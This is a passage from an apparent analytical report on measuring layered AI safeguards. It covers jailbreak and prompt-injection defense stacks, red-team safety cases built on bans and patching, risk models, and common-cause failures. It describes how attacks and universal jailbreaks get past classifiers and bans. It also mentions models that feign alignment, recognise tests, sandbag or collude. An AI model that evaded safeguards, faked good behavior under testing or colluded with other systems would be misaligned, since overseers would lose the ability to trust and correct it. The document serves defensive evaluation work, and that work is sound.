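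It is also a weak test of whether safeguards share flaws. Five of the six layers barely changed the program's success rate, so comparing two of them was almost the same as comparing the unprotected model with itself, and φ was almost certain to be near the control's value. The result might be different for two layers that each stop most attacks.

The classifier's pairs have much lower φ, between 0.01 and 0.11, but these values are also misleading as evidence of independence. When attack success rates are as unequal as the classifier's 3% and the likelihood filter's 72%, φ can't exceed about 0.11. The researchers found that maximum value for this pair, which means nearly everything that got past the classifier also got past the filter.

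The control needs several repeats. On Llama-2, φ between the first two runs was 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. A third run reduced the average to 0.30, and eight of the 21 pairs then exceeded that average. The program succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors with that model, so a few changed results moved φ a long way. This problem will be worse with better-protected models, because testers will have fewer successful attacks to compare.

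### Why separate figures do not add up to a stack

The six layers without the classifier give the clearest comparison between a stack and its parts, because enough attacks succeeded to measure a difference. A developer who had only tested each layer separately could try to predict the stack's performance in two ways.

Multiplying the six attack success rates in the table, which gives about 14%, would be the wrong way to estimate the success rate against the whole stack, even if the layers were independent. Each rate describes a layer together with the model behind it, and the unprotected model already resists 26% of attempts, so multiplying counts that resistance six times. Six layers that did nothing would each show a 74% rate, and the product would be 16%, which would make a stack with no working safeguards look excellent.

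The other way is to count the behaviors that the program obtained against all six layers when it attacked each one separately. This uses the actual overlap, so it doesn't assume that the layers are independent. By this count, 47% of attempts should have gotten through the full stack, but 57% did when the researchers attacked it. The best single layer, the majority vote, let through 65%. Stacking all six therefore seems to have helped, but by about seven points instead of the 17 that the separate tests suggested.

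The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers. Each pair let through seven to nine percentage points more attempts than they had predicted from attacking the layers separately, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone. With Llama-2, they predicted that 1% of attempts would get past the six layers, but 6% did, compared with 5% for one of those layers alone.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute these gaps to interactions between the layers. Luck in the attacks may explain much of them, at least for the pairs. The program succeeds on 74% of attempts against the unprotected model, but not on exactly the same behaviors each time. With a φ of 0.62 between runs, the chance that two separate runs both succeed on a behavior is

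0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

If a stack had two layers that did nothing, the prediction from attacking each layer separately would be that 67% of attempts get through, but the true figure would be 74%. That seven-point gap involves no interaction between layers, yet it is about as large as the gaps for the real pairs. One of those pairs, the likelihood filter and the token filter, blocked almost none of this program's prompts and so had little opportunity to interact. Requiring six successes instead of two can only lower the prediction further, so luck probably also accounts for part of the six-layer stack's ten-point gap.

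Whichever explanation is right, a developer who counts only the behaviors that every layer missed in separate attacks will mistake searches that failed by bad luck for evidence of protection, and testing more layers will produce more of these mistakes. Developers can reduce the problem by attacking each layer several times and counting a behavior as blocked by that layer only if every search fails.

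Grading errors add some uncertainty. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, but a human annotator who checked 618 of the harder cases judged more of them harmful. Using the human labels raised the layers' attack success rates by up to six percentage points. The gap between the classifier and the other layers is much too large for grading errors to matter, but differences of seven points are less certain.

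The prediction can also be too pessimistic. In the first version of the study, the results of attacking each layer separately implied that 19% of attempts would get past the same six kinds of layer, but the program got nothing through the assembled stack because it never found a prompt that passed all the filters at once. For the revision, the researchers reset the thresholds using separate harmless text, corrected a flaw that could make searches against different layers duplicate each other, and added the repeats. The six-layer result rose from 0% to 57%. A developer who gets a zero should check whether the attacker had a realistic chance of success before crediting the stack.

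### Interactions between layers

Harmless requests provide clearer evidence of interactions, because they involve no attack program and chance has almost no effect on the results. When the researchers tested the seven layers separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83 in all three rounds. It refused the same 60, plus 23 that no layer had refused alone.

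The likely cause is that two of the layers change how the model produces its answer. The refusal prompt adds instructions, and the majority vote replaces one request with several altered copies. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone, and some other layers then examine a request or model state that has already changed. The assembled stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake.

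If the layers had refused requests independently, about 81% would have gone unanswered, which is close to the measured 83% only by coincidence. The layers' separate refusals overlap a good deal, which lowers the total to 60%, and interactions between the layers then raise it to 83%.

The classifier alone refused 26% of the matched harmless requests. Adding the other six layers stopped two more of the 300 attacks but raised false refusals to four in five. No company could sell an assistant that refused so many reasonable requests, so in practice a developer would loosen or remove some layers, and the 2% measured for the full stack would no longer apply.

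Defenses can also interact in ways that stop a system from working, which can make it look secure. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defenses in 66 combinations, with more than 26,000 runs, on agents that read emails, files and web pages where an attacker may have hidden instructions. With no defenses, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks and fell for 13.3% of the attacks. With one stack of four defenses, none of the attacks succeeded, largely because the agent had stopped working. It completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, compared with 57.5% when it had two of those defenses and 50% when it had the other two.

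The researchers compared each of the 38 failed tasks with runs that used only some of the defenses. Six failures came from a single defense, and two were unclear. The other 30, or 79%, appeared only when defenses were combined. In a separate example, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defense added markers to the title, which caused a second defense to process text it would otherwise have left alone. The second defense treated "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, so the agent wrote only "me". Reversing the order of the two defenses fixed the problem.

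In the four-defense stack, a small change that preserved information about the source of each piece of text raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no attack from the standard set succeeded. End-to-end results alone would not have led the researchers to this change, because those results show that a task failed but not where in the stack it failed.

With a simpler stack of two other defenses, the agent completed 77.5% of tasks, and the stack let through 0.4% of the standard attacks. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each complete stack, both the two-defense and the four-defense stack let through 8 of 100. The attacks on the two-defense stack were somewhat stronger, judging by their success rate against the undefended agent (18%, compared with 14% for the attacks on the four-defense stack). The four-defense stack made the agent almost useless but was not measurably safer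 than the simpler stack against tailored attacks.

The order of the components can also matter. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, combined two safeguards that modify the user's request before it reaches the model. The safeguards cut attack success by 21.9% in one order and by 30.5% in the other, but the second order lowered the quality of ordinary answers more. An end-to-end result therefore applies only to the order tested, and a developer that rearranges the layers needs to test the stack again.

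### One strong layer or several weak ones

These results support an argument against adding layers by default. A developer's limited budget for engineers, testing and computing power may be better spent on one strong layer than on several weak ones. An attacker skilled enough to beat one weak filter may beat five with little extra effort, so the number of filters can overstate the protection they give. Each added layer also brings more false refusals and more possible interactions, and makes the system harder to examine thoroughly.

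In the seven-layer study, the classifier alone did far better against the first attack program than the other six layers combined. It let through 3% of attempts and refused 26% of harmless requests, while the other six together let through 57% of attempts and refused 82% of harmless requests. Similarly, Luo and Han found that one good classifier for incoming requests cut attack success by 79.9%, while the best combination of safeguards that modify requests cut it by 30.5%.

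However, they also provide the best evidence for combining layers. They tried 19 attacks on unprotected models, chose five to represent them, and used those to test single defenses and combinations from a pool of 15. The table shows how much of the original attack success remained on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Defense | Attack success remaining |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier for requests | 20.1% |
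| Two classifiers for requests | 13.3% |
| Two classifiers for requests and two for answers | 5.4% |
| Six safeguards, including one that modifies the request | 2.6% |

The six-safeguard stack also worked on newer models, removing all of the measured attack success on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while neither model rejected any of them without the stack. These stacks did much better than the six weak layers around Vicuna, probably because most of their components stop a large share of attacks on their own.

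The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of attacks. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses. The agent stacks in *DefenseComposer* also looked nearly perfect until somebody designed attacks for them. The results therefore show that combining layers can increase protection against attackers who use known methods, as many real attackers do, but they are much weaker evidence of protection against an expert who studies the stack.

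The second program's results in the seven-layer study also weaken the case for relying on a single layer. The classifier let through 3% in one test and 19% in another, so depending on it alone is risky. The refusal prompt did better against the program that got past the classifier most often. The two programs exposed different weaknesses, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of attacker will appear.

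A reasonable policy is to make one layer strong first, then add others only if they stop attacks that it misses. The gate study showed that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to whether it will do this, so Yang advises choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled system. The first version of the seven-layer study similarly recommended using correlations to choose layers. The revision no longer supports this for its own stack, because the differences between pairs of layers were too small to rank the pairs, but it still recommends attacking the whole stack.

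### What each kind of test can support

Testing layers separately takes few resources and shows which layers have any effect. It also helps developers find faults, as in the agent study, and can expose reliance on a single layer. With the unprotected model as a baseline, a developer can use these tests to support a claim such as "this classifier reduced the first program's success from 74% to 3%." They can't support a figure for the whole stack. An estimate combined from separate tests doesn't seem to be a reliable best case either, although Alotaibi and colleagues describe it as a best case. The first version's prediction was 19%, but the result was 0%.

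An end-to-end test measures the system that people will actually use, including every interaction between its layers. It can support a claim that a particular attacker with a particular budget obtained harmful results in 2% of attempts on this version of the stack. It doesn't show that the system has defense in depth, because one good layer and six ineffective ones can produce the same 2% as seven useful layers. The developer should also publish the false refusal rate, or the task completion rate for an agent, from the same configuration.

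That claim needs end-to-end tests with one layer missing. The tester switches off a layer, lets the attacker search again for prompts that beat the remaining stack, and repeats this for each layer in turn. Reusing the old prompts would underestimate how much removing the layer weakens the stack. The seven-layer study includes one such test, without the classifier. It was the study's most revealing test, and it gave the researchers enough successful attacks to compare the other layers, which they couldn't do while the classifier was blocking nearly every attack.

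Testing a seven-layer stack with each layer turned off in turn takes seven more rounds of attacks, which would be expensive with human experts. A developer could use automated attackers for these rounds and have experts test only the full stack and the version whose missing layer caused the largest increase in attack success. If attack success stays low whichever layer is off, the developer can claim in the safety case that the system would withstand that kind of attacker after losing any one layer. If removing a layer raises attack success from 2% to 57%, the developer should treat that layer as the main safeguard and concentrate the safety case's evidence there, including tests with very different attackers.

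## Counting account bans, identity checks and patching

Account bans, identity checks and patching are hard to combine with miss rates. Testers can count a miss when a harmful request gets past a classifier. But a banned user might return with a new account the next day, in three weeks or never, and an attacker has to look for another way in after a patch.

Bans and patches work by delaying attackers. A developer could define a miss rate for bans as the share of banned users who return, but the figure would depend on how long the testers waited. It would also be a share of people, whereas a classifier's miss rate is a share of requests, so multiplying the two would not give a joint miss rate.

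Clymer and colleagues, whose example stack includes all these layers, therefore measure in days how much the whole stack slows attackers down. Their safety case, published in May 2025, follows the five steps of the British guidance. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some components separately and combines the results into one estimate of the delay.

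Delay protects people only if it makes attackers give up or gives the developer time to react. The attacker in this safety case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. This attacker needs many answers over a long period and may well lose patience. If a single answer were enough to cause great harm, a ban after the fifth suspicious request would come too late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

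### The main test, without real bans

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project a novice would attempt. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to give to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it must show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike.

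A red team of paid contractors and bounty hunters then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword or split a request, tackle the requests in any order and use whatever a novice could obtain, including methods for sale on black markets. They submit the useful parts of the assistant's answers for grading, at most once every five minutes. Grades run from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The test produces a curve for each member, showing how many requests they got answered after a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards.

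The developer does not ban anyone during this test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would vary more. Instead, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

### Separate tests of bans and patches

A second test determines the size of the penalty. In this test, a different red team looks for ways around the identity checks that keep banned users out. Real attackers might also use illegal methods, so experts estimate how much time those would save. The developer has to run this test only once for each set of identity checks.

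Suppose the ban test finds that returning after a ban takes five days. If the system would have banned a member of the main red team three times before the last request, the developer adds 15 days to that person's curve. The developer then combines all the members' curves into a single distribution and extends it beyond the period the tests covered.

Tests can also understate how much patching helps. In deployment, a novice who finds a bypass might use a few answers and spend the rest of the day on practical work, and the next daily update may block the bypass. A tester has no practical work to do and could get every request on the list answered before the update. The developer therefore patches the test system every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first.

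Testers may find too few bypasses for the main test to show much about patching. The developer can then make several variations of each bypass, give each variation to a different tester, and observe how long it keeps working. This yields several results from each bypass.

### Are the separate tests conservative?

A test is conservative if its errors make the safeguards look weaker than they are. The safety case depends on a chain of claims that the tests are conservative, and most of the evidence for those claims is expert judgment.

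| Claim | Evidence the developer offers | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble what novices would ask | Expert assessment | The experts overlooked an easier route to the same harm |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in deployment | Only the patching schedule differs, and novices can't benefit from more than three answers a day | Novices collect many answers in one evening and use them later |
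| The red team is more capable than the average novice | The developer hires for skill, pays for success and gives the team at least as much information and money as a novice has | One of thousands of users finds a method that the red team missed, and publishes it |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in deployment | Experts consider deliberate deception by the model implausible | The model recognizes tests and acts more cautiously in them |
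| The developer has not overstated the time cost of bans | A skilled, well-paid team ran the ban test, and experts adjusted for illegal methods | New accounts become easier to get after the test |

The second claim is the most open to dispute. Patching after three answers makes the test system harder to beat than the deployed one, whereas a conservative test would normally make it easier. Clymer and colleagues justify this by assuming that a novice has no use for a fourth answer on the same day. That may hold if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but an attacker who knows most of the questions in advance could collect answers for later use. The fourth claim needs fresh evidence for each new model because it rests partly on the argument that models at the time could not fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing.

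Some testing choices clearly overstate the danger. For example, testers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs the answers in a particular order.

### From delay to risk

The tests produce a number of days, which is not enough to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues convert the days into risk with an "uplift model", which estimates how much higher expected harm is with the protected assistant than in a world without the assistant.

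The model compares three situations: no assistant (none), an assistant without safeguards (pre) and an assistant with them (post). It uses these quantities:

- *T* is the time an attacker is willing to put into an attempt. It varies from person to person, and f_T(t) is its probability density.
- *a* is the expected number of attempts, here per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
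- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt of length *t* succeeds in each of the three situations.
- *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered so far.
- *Q* is the number of such requests a novice would make per day if the assistant had no safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time the attacker has to spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. It is a random variable, because some attackers are luckier or more skilled than others.

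Threat experts estimate *T*, *a*, *D* and p_none. They use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate p_pre and *Q*, and the red-team tests supply E(r). The central relation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, an attacker needs r/Q days to get *r* answers without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The answers are the same in both cases and give the attacker the same chance of success.

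The risk with the protected assistant is then

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

where the integral covers every possible length of attempt from zero upwards. The risk without an assistant, R(none), has the same form with p_none(t), and the uplift is R(post) − R(none).

The paper's formula for R(none) contains p_pre instead of p_none. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's definitions. With the formula as printed, the calculated uplift could never be above zero, because an attacker never does better against the protected assistant than against the unprotected one. Even useless safeguards would therefore pass.

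### An invented example

Suppose a harmful project requires 40 answers (*r* = 40) and a novice with an unprotected assistant would get two a day (*Q* = 2). The project would then take 20 days. Evading the refusals and classifiers adds 25 days, and three bans at five days each add 15. The total added time, E(40), is 40 days, so the project takes 60 days.

Suppose also that people make ten attempts a year, and that an attempt has a 2% chance of success if the project is completed and none otherwise. The project takes 100 days without AI. Of all attempts, 80% last at least 20 days, 10% last at least 60 and 5% last at least 100. All these numbers are made up.

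| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 80% | 10 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.16 |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 10% | 10 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.02 |
| No assistant | 100 | 5% | 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 |

The safeguards cut the expected successes from 0.16 to 0.02 a year. The uplift is 0.01 successes a year, and the developer would multiply this by *D* to get the expected damage. The misprinted formula would give 0.02 − 0.16, or −0.14, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant makes the world safer.

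Anyone who keeps going for 60 days gets all 40 answers, so these safeguards have a 100% miss rate when measured by whether the attacker eventually gets each answer. Yet they prevent seven out of eight successes, because most people stop before day 60.

The eightfold reduction depends on how many people would persist for 60 days compared with 20. The number of attempts, the 2% chance and the damage cancel out when we compare the first two rows. If 30% lasted 60 days instead of 10%, the protected figure would triple to 0.06. A red team can't measure how long would-be attackers stay motivated, because its members are doing a paid job.

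The model also makes other simplifying assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that all of them can be made conservative. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which overstates the risk if safeguards discourage some people from trying. But a capable assistant might also tempt people who would never have tried without it, and the developer would then have to raise *a* for the situations with an assistant. Another assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if one attacker publishes a bypass and everyone else's E(r) falls at once.

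### One bypass can remove several delays

The example adds 25 days of evasion to 15 days of bans, which assumes that every attacker faces both delays. But the later layers in the example stack depend heavily on the classifiers.

| Layer | What sets it off | Effect on a bypass the classifiers don't notice |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Repeated suspicious requests | None |
| Reports to the authorities | Serious incidents in the logs, after human review | None |
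| Identity checks on returning users | A ban | None |
| Patching | Output classifiers, reports on the internet or bounty submissions | Only if somebody reports the method |

If an attacker has a bypass that the classifiers don't detect, both delays disappear. The project takes 20 days again, and the expected number of successes returns to 0.16 a year, as if the assistant had no safeguards.

A developer who treated the two delays as independent would expect bans to still add 15 days after the 25 days from evasion were lost, so the project would take 35 days. If the share of attempts still going falls evenly between day 20 and day 60, about 54% would last that long, and the developer would expect 0.11 successes instead of 0.16.

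If only one attacker in ten has such a bypass, the expected number of successes is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.034, which is 70% above the 0.02 that the developer calculated. Nearly half of those expected successes come from the tenth of attackers whom the system never detects.

The main test run by Clymer and colleagues partly addresses this problem by adding ban time only when the system would have banned the tester. A tester who finds an undetected bypass gets no added time, so that person's curve shows requests answered quickly. For attacks the red team discovers, the two tests do not assume that detection and bans are independent. The danger is a bypass the red team misses, because the developer's curves then include ban delays that a real attacker would avoid.

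Bans can also make a poor classifier much more useful. Suppose a classifier detects only 10% of harmful requests. If its misses are independent across requests, the chance that it detects at least one of an attacker's 40 requests is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. This makes long projects risky for the attacker even when each request is fairly safe. But if the classifier misses one attacker's whole style of request, it may miss all 40. A safety case that relies on bans should therefore report how often the system detects whole campaigns as well as individual requests.

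How much a ban hinders a user also depends on who has to prove their identity. The hypothetical developer uses a check such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. Actual checks may cover fewer people. When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that users would need them for "certain capabilities." In June, SC Media described a policy change, due on July 8, under which Anthropic might ask a small subset of users with flagged accounts for a selfie and a passport or driver's license as part of an appeals process.

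Anthropic's identity check rejects photocopies, student cards and digital IDs, so it is fairly strict. But if a company checks only some accounts, its ban test has to measure how long a banned user takes to return through an unchecked account.

### How long the developer has to respond

Tests before release can't establish the risk conclusively, because far more people will look for weaknesses afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer continue red-teaming during deployment and recalculate the risk as results arrive. If the estimate is on course to exceed the acceptable limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and recommend that developers practice their response before release.

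To find out whether a month is fast enough, they simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears. This is a method that gets the same answers to any question as unrestricted access would. The simulation works as follows:

1. Attempts begin at random times, and each attacker progresses at the slow pace that the safeguards impose.
2. On a chosen day, the safeguards stop working for everyone.
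3. The simulation finds how far each attacker has got, locates the same chance of success on the curve for the unprotected assistant, and lets the attacker continue from there at the faster pace.
4. After many runs, the average shows how the yearly rate of expected harm changes after the failure.

In their example, the risk climbs quickly and settles at a new, higher level. It takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it. (The printed pseudocode appears to count the progress made before the failure twice. This would overstate the risk.)

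The three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month starts when it identifies the rising risk, so on these figures the developer has two months to notice. That may be plenty if somebody posts the method on a public forum or claims a bounty for it. If a small group keeps the method private and the classifiers don't detect it, the developer may notice nothing in those two months. The simulation is then too pessimistic in another respect, though, because only that group benefits.

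The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people make attempts. That assumption is doubtful if the jailbreak becomes widely known, because it could attract people who had been waiting for an easier way.

The three-month figure depends on the example's parameters, especially the length of a project. With the invented 20-day project, taking a month to close a bypass would be much too slow. Suppose every attacker learns of the bypass on the same day and the developer closes it 30 days later. An attacker who starts when the bypass becomes known finishes ten days before the fix. One who was already 30 days into a 60-day project has half the answers and needs only ten more days.

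If, as before, the share of attempts still going falls evenly between day 20 and day 60, that month produces about 0.019 expected successes, almost as many as a whole year with working safeguards. A developer facing this threat would need to respond within days and show that it could detect the bypass that quickly.

### Building risk from the steps of an attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) starts from the attack instead of the safeguards. It breaks a risk into four factors: the number of people who attempt an attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then splits the chance of success into the steps an attacker must complete, estimates the probability of each step given success in the previous one, and multiplies these probabilities.

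They first estimate every factor for a world without AI, mainly from historical data. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. For each estimate, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them.

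Finally, a computer draws thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges. Each combination uses only one expert's estimates, so it does not mix one person's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the second. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Getting enough expert time was a serious obstacle. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts.

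In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the damage apparently fell. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the historical estimates. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, so part of the fall may come from the method rather than from AI.

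In the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts can be compared directly, their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. The simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. These differences compounded when the model multiplied the factors, so the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was at times more than ten times larger than the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

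Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of the cyber models. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, because determined attackers could get around the safeguards of the time. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

For the invented project, an access probability of one in eight would reproduce the drop from 0.16 to 0.02. That probability could describe a stack that any attacker can get through after 40 extra days, though most give up first, or one that lets one attacker in eight through immediately and blocks the rest permanently. The first stack gives the developer time to notice and respond, while the second gives it almost none against the attackers who get through. A model of bans and patching therefore needs to include time, as the uplift model does.

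An advantage of the step-by-step method is that it estimates the number of attackers separately, so it can represent people who decide to try because a capable assistant is available. It also identifies which steps hold attackers back, so a developer could concentrate its safeguards on requests about those steps. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue for using probabilities rather than costs because probabilities apply to more kinds of risk and don't require converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They see the two approaches as complementary and concede that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift.

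Multiplying the probabilities of the steps raises the same question about independence as multiplying across layers. Conditioning each step on the previous one accounts for some of the dependence, but the model still leaves out some connections. For example, more people may attempt an attack when it has a higher chance of success. The methodology paper also describes a common cause of error that would affect every scenario. If the tests underestimate what an AI system can do, because the testers did not try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly, all the risk estimates will be too low.

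### Objections to uncertain inputs

Both approaches depend on numbers that nobody knows well. No one has counted the novices who would spend 60 days on a weapon, and a survey of experts may only express guesses as precise figures. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but that a developer should be cautious if the model's conclusion changes with its small details.

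One remedy is to choose pessimistic values throughout, but several pessimistic choices multiplied together can make almost any assistant look unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations could be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A developer could instead show how the result changes across the plausible range of each input. In the invented example, a reviewer would then focus on the share of attempts that last 60 days.

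Another objection is that experts are biased and may overlook some of the information they receive. In the cyber study, one expert apparently ignored the historical figure for a factor, estimating a value three times lower with AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates where data are scarce, and that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. As a check, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities one expert was reviewing, along with their stated reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, and an expert's ability to spot bad estimates doesn't show that the accepted ones are right.

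Experts' ranges are also a poor guide to rare disasters. The experts are estimating averages, so an attack a thousand times worse than usual may barely change their answers, even if such attacks account for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modeling them separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the cyber study's exact numbers.

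Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should use experiments on people to measure how much more harm a user could cause with a frontier model than with conventional tools. Such experiments could replace guesses for p_none and p_pre in the uplift model with much better values, because researchers would observe how far novices get in a given time with and without the assistant. They would be less useful for estimating *T*, since volunteers have different motives from attackers.

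The cyber study gives two reasons why such experiments can't fully replace expert estimates. Some are impossible to run, since no researcher can recruit a state's intelligence service to attack real targets with and without AI. Experiments also measure only existing systems, while a developer may need to plan safeguards for a model it has not yet built. Murray and colleagues still want to use experiments as a check, and propose publishing their predictions before the results of uplift studies are available.

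## Limiting the claim when shared failures cannot be tested

Some shared failures are too rare to show up in a test of practical size, and others depend on events that haven't happened yet. For example, two classifiers can do well in every joint test and still fail together if a faulty update later reaches both.

More testing doesn't solve this when the claimed rate is very low. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test about 30 million harmful cases without a joint miss to claim a joint miss rate below one in ten million. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. They also found the other arguments for the assumption too weak to replace experiments. A developer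 can still list the possible common causes, work out how high the joint miss rate could be, and claim no more protection than that rate supports.

### Mapping common causes

In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the last mechanism prevented a nuclear explosion (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms would have ignored the possibility that a single accident could disable several of them, since they were all on the same plane.

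A map of common causes lists what the layers of a stack share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives such a list for AI systems that write, defend and test software. The table adapts that list to safeguards and adds staff and infrastructure.

| What the layers share | How they could fail together | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An input that fools one layer also fools the other | Whether both miss the same attacks in a test |
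| Training data | Both have the same gaps, or both learn from data that an attacker planted | How far the data overlap |
| Vendor | Both went through the same safety training and the same tests | Whether layers from different vendors miss fewer cases together |
| Staff | One team builds the same misunderstanding into every layer | Who designed each layer, and who outside the team reviewed it |
| Infrastructure | One outage, stolen password or wrong setting disables several layers | What still works when a shared service is off |
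| Detection signal | Every layer looks for the same sign of harm, and an attack hides it | Whether a layer reads wording, internal activity, actions or account history |
| Written policy | The policy leaves out a harm, so every layer correctly allows it | Whether somebody has compared the policy with the harms it should prevent |

For the event in each row, the developer crosses out every layer it could disable and looks at what remains. Suppose a company builds its input and output classifiers from the same model as the assistant and bans users when the classifiers raise an alert. One flaw in that base model could defeat the refusal training, both classifiers and the bans, but a rule that prevents the assistant from opening certain files would still work.

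Organizational independence is a poor substitute for this exercise. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires the people who verify a system to be technically, managerially and financially independent of those who build it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

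Dung and Mai made a similar map for alignment techniques, which are ways of getting a model to behave as intended. They chose seven.

- **Human feedback** trains a model toward answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those people with an AI system that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
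- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty and alters it.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined results.

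They then asked whether each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
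| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

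The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models fail under nearly the same conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share the same six of seven failure conditions, and human feedback fails under five of those six. Using all three together would therefore leave five conditions uncovered. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only dangerous generalization could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining these two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

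Dung and Mai used their judgment of the research literature to fill in the table. For example, they ruled out collusion for human feedback because the training signal comes directly from people. They decided that AI feedback probably doesn't prevent broad misbehavior after narrow training, although they didn't know whether the models in the original study had been trained with AI feedback. They expected debate to fail at extreme levels of ability because people might understand an argument between superhuman systems no better than gorillas understand one between people.

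Some entries in Dung and Mai's table could easily have been different. The table does not list deception and collusion as failure conditions for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. They also call extreme ability a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text, but put a question mark in the table. They describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain."

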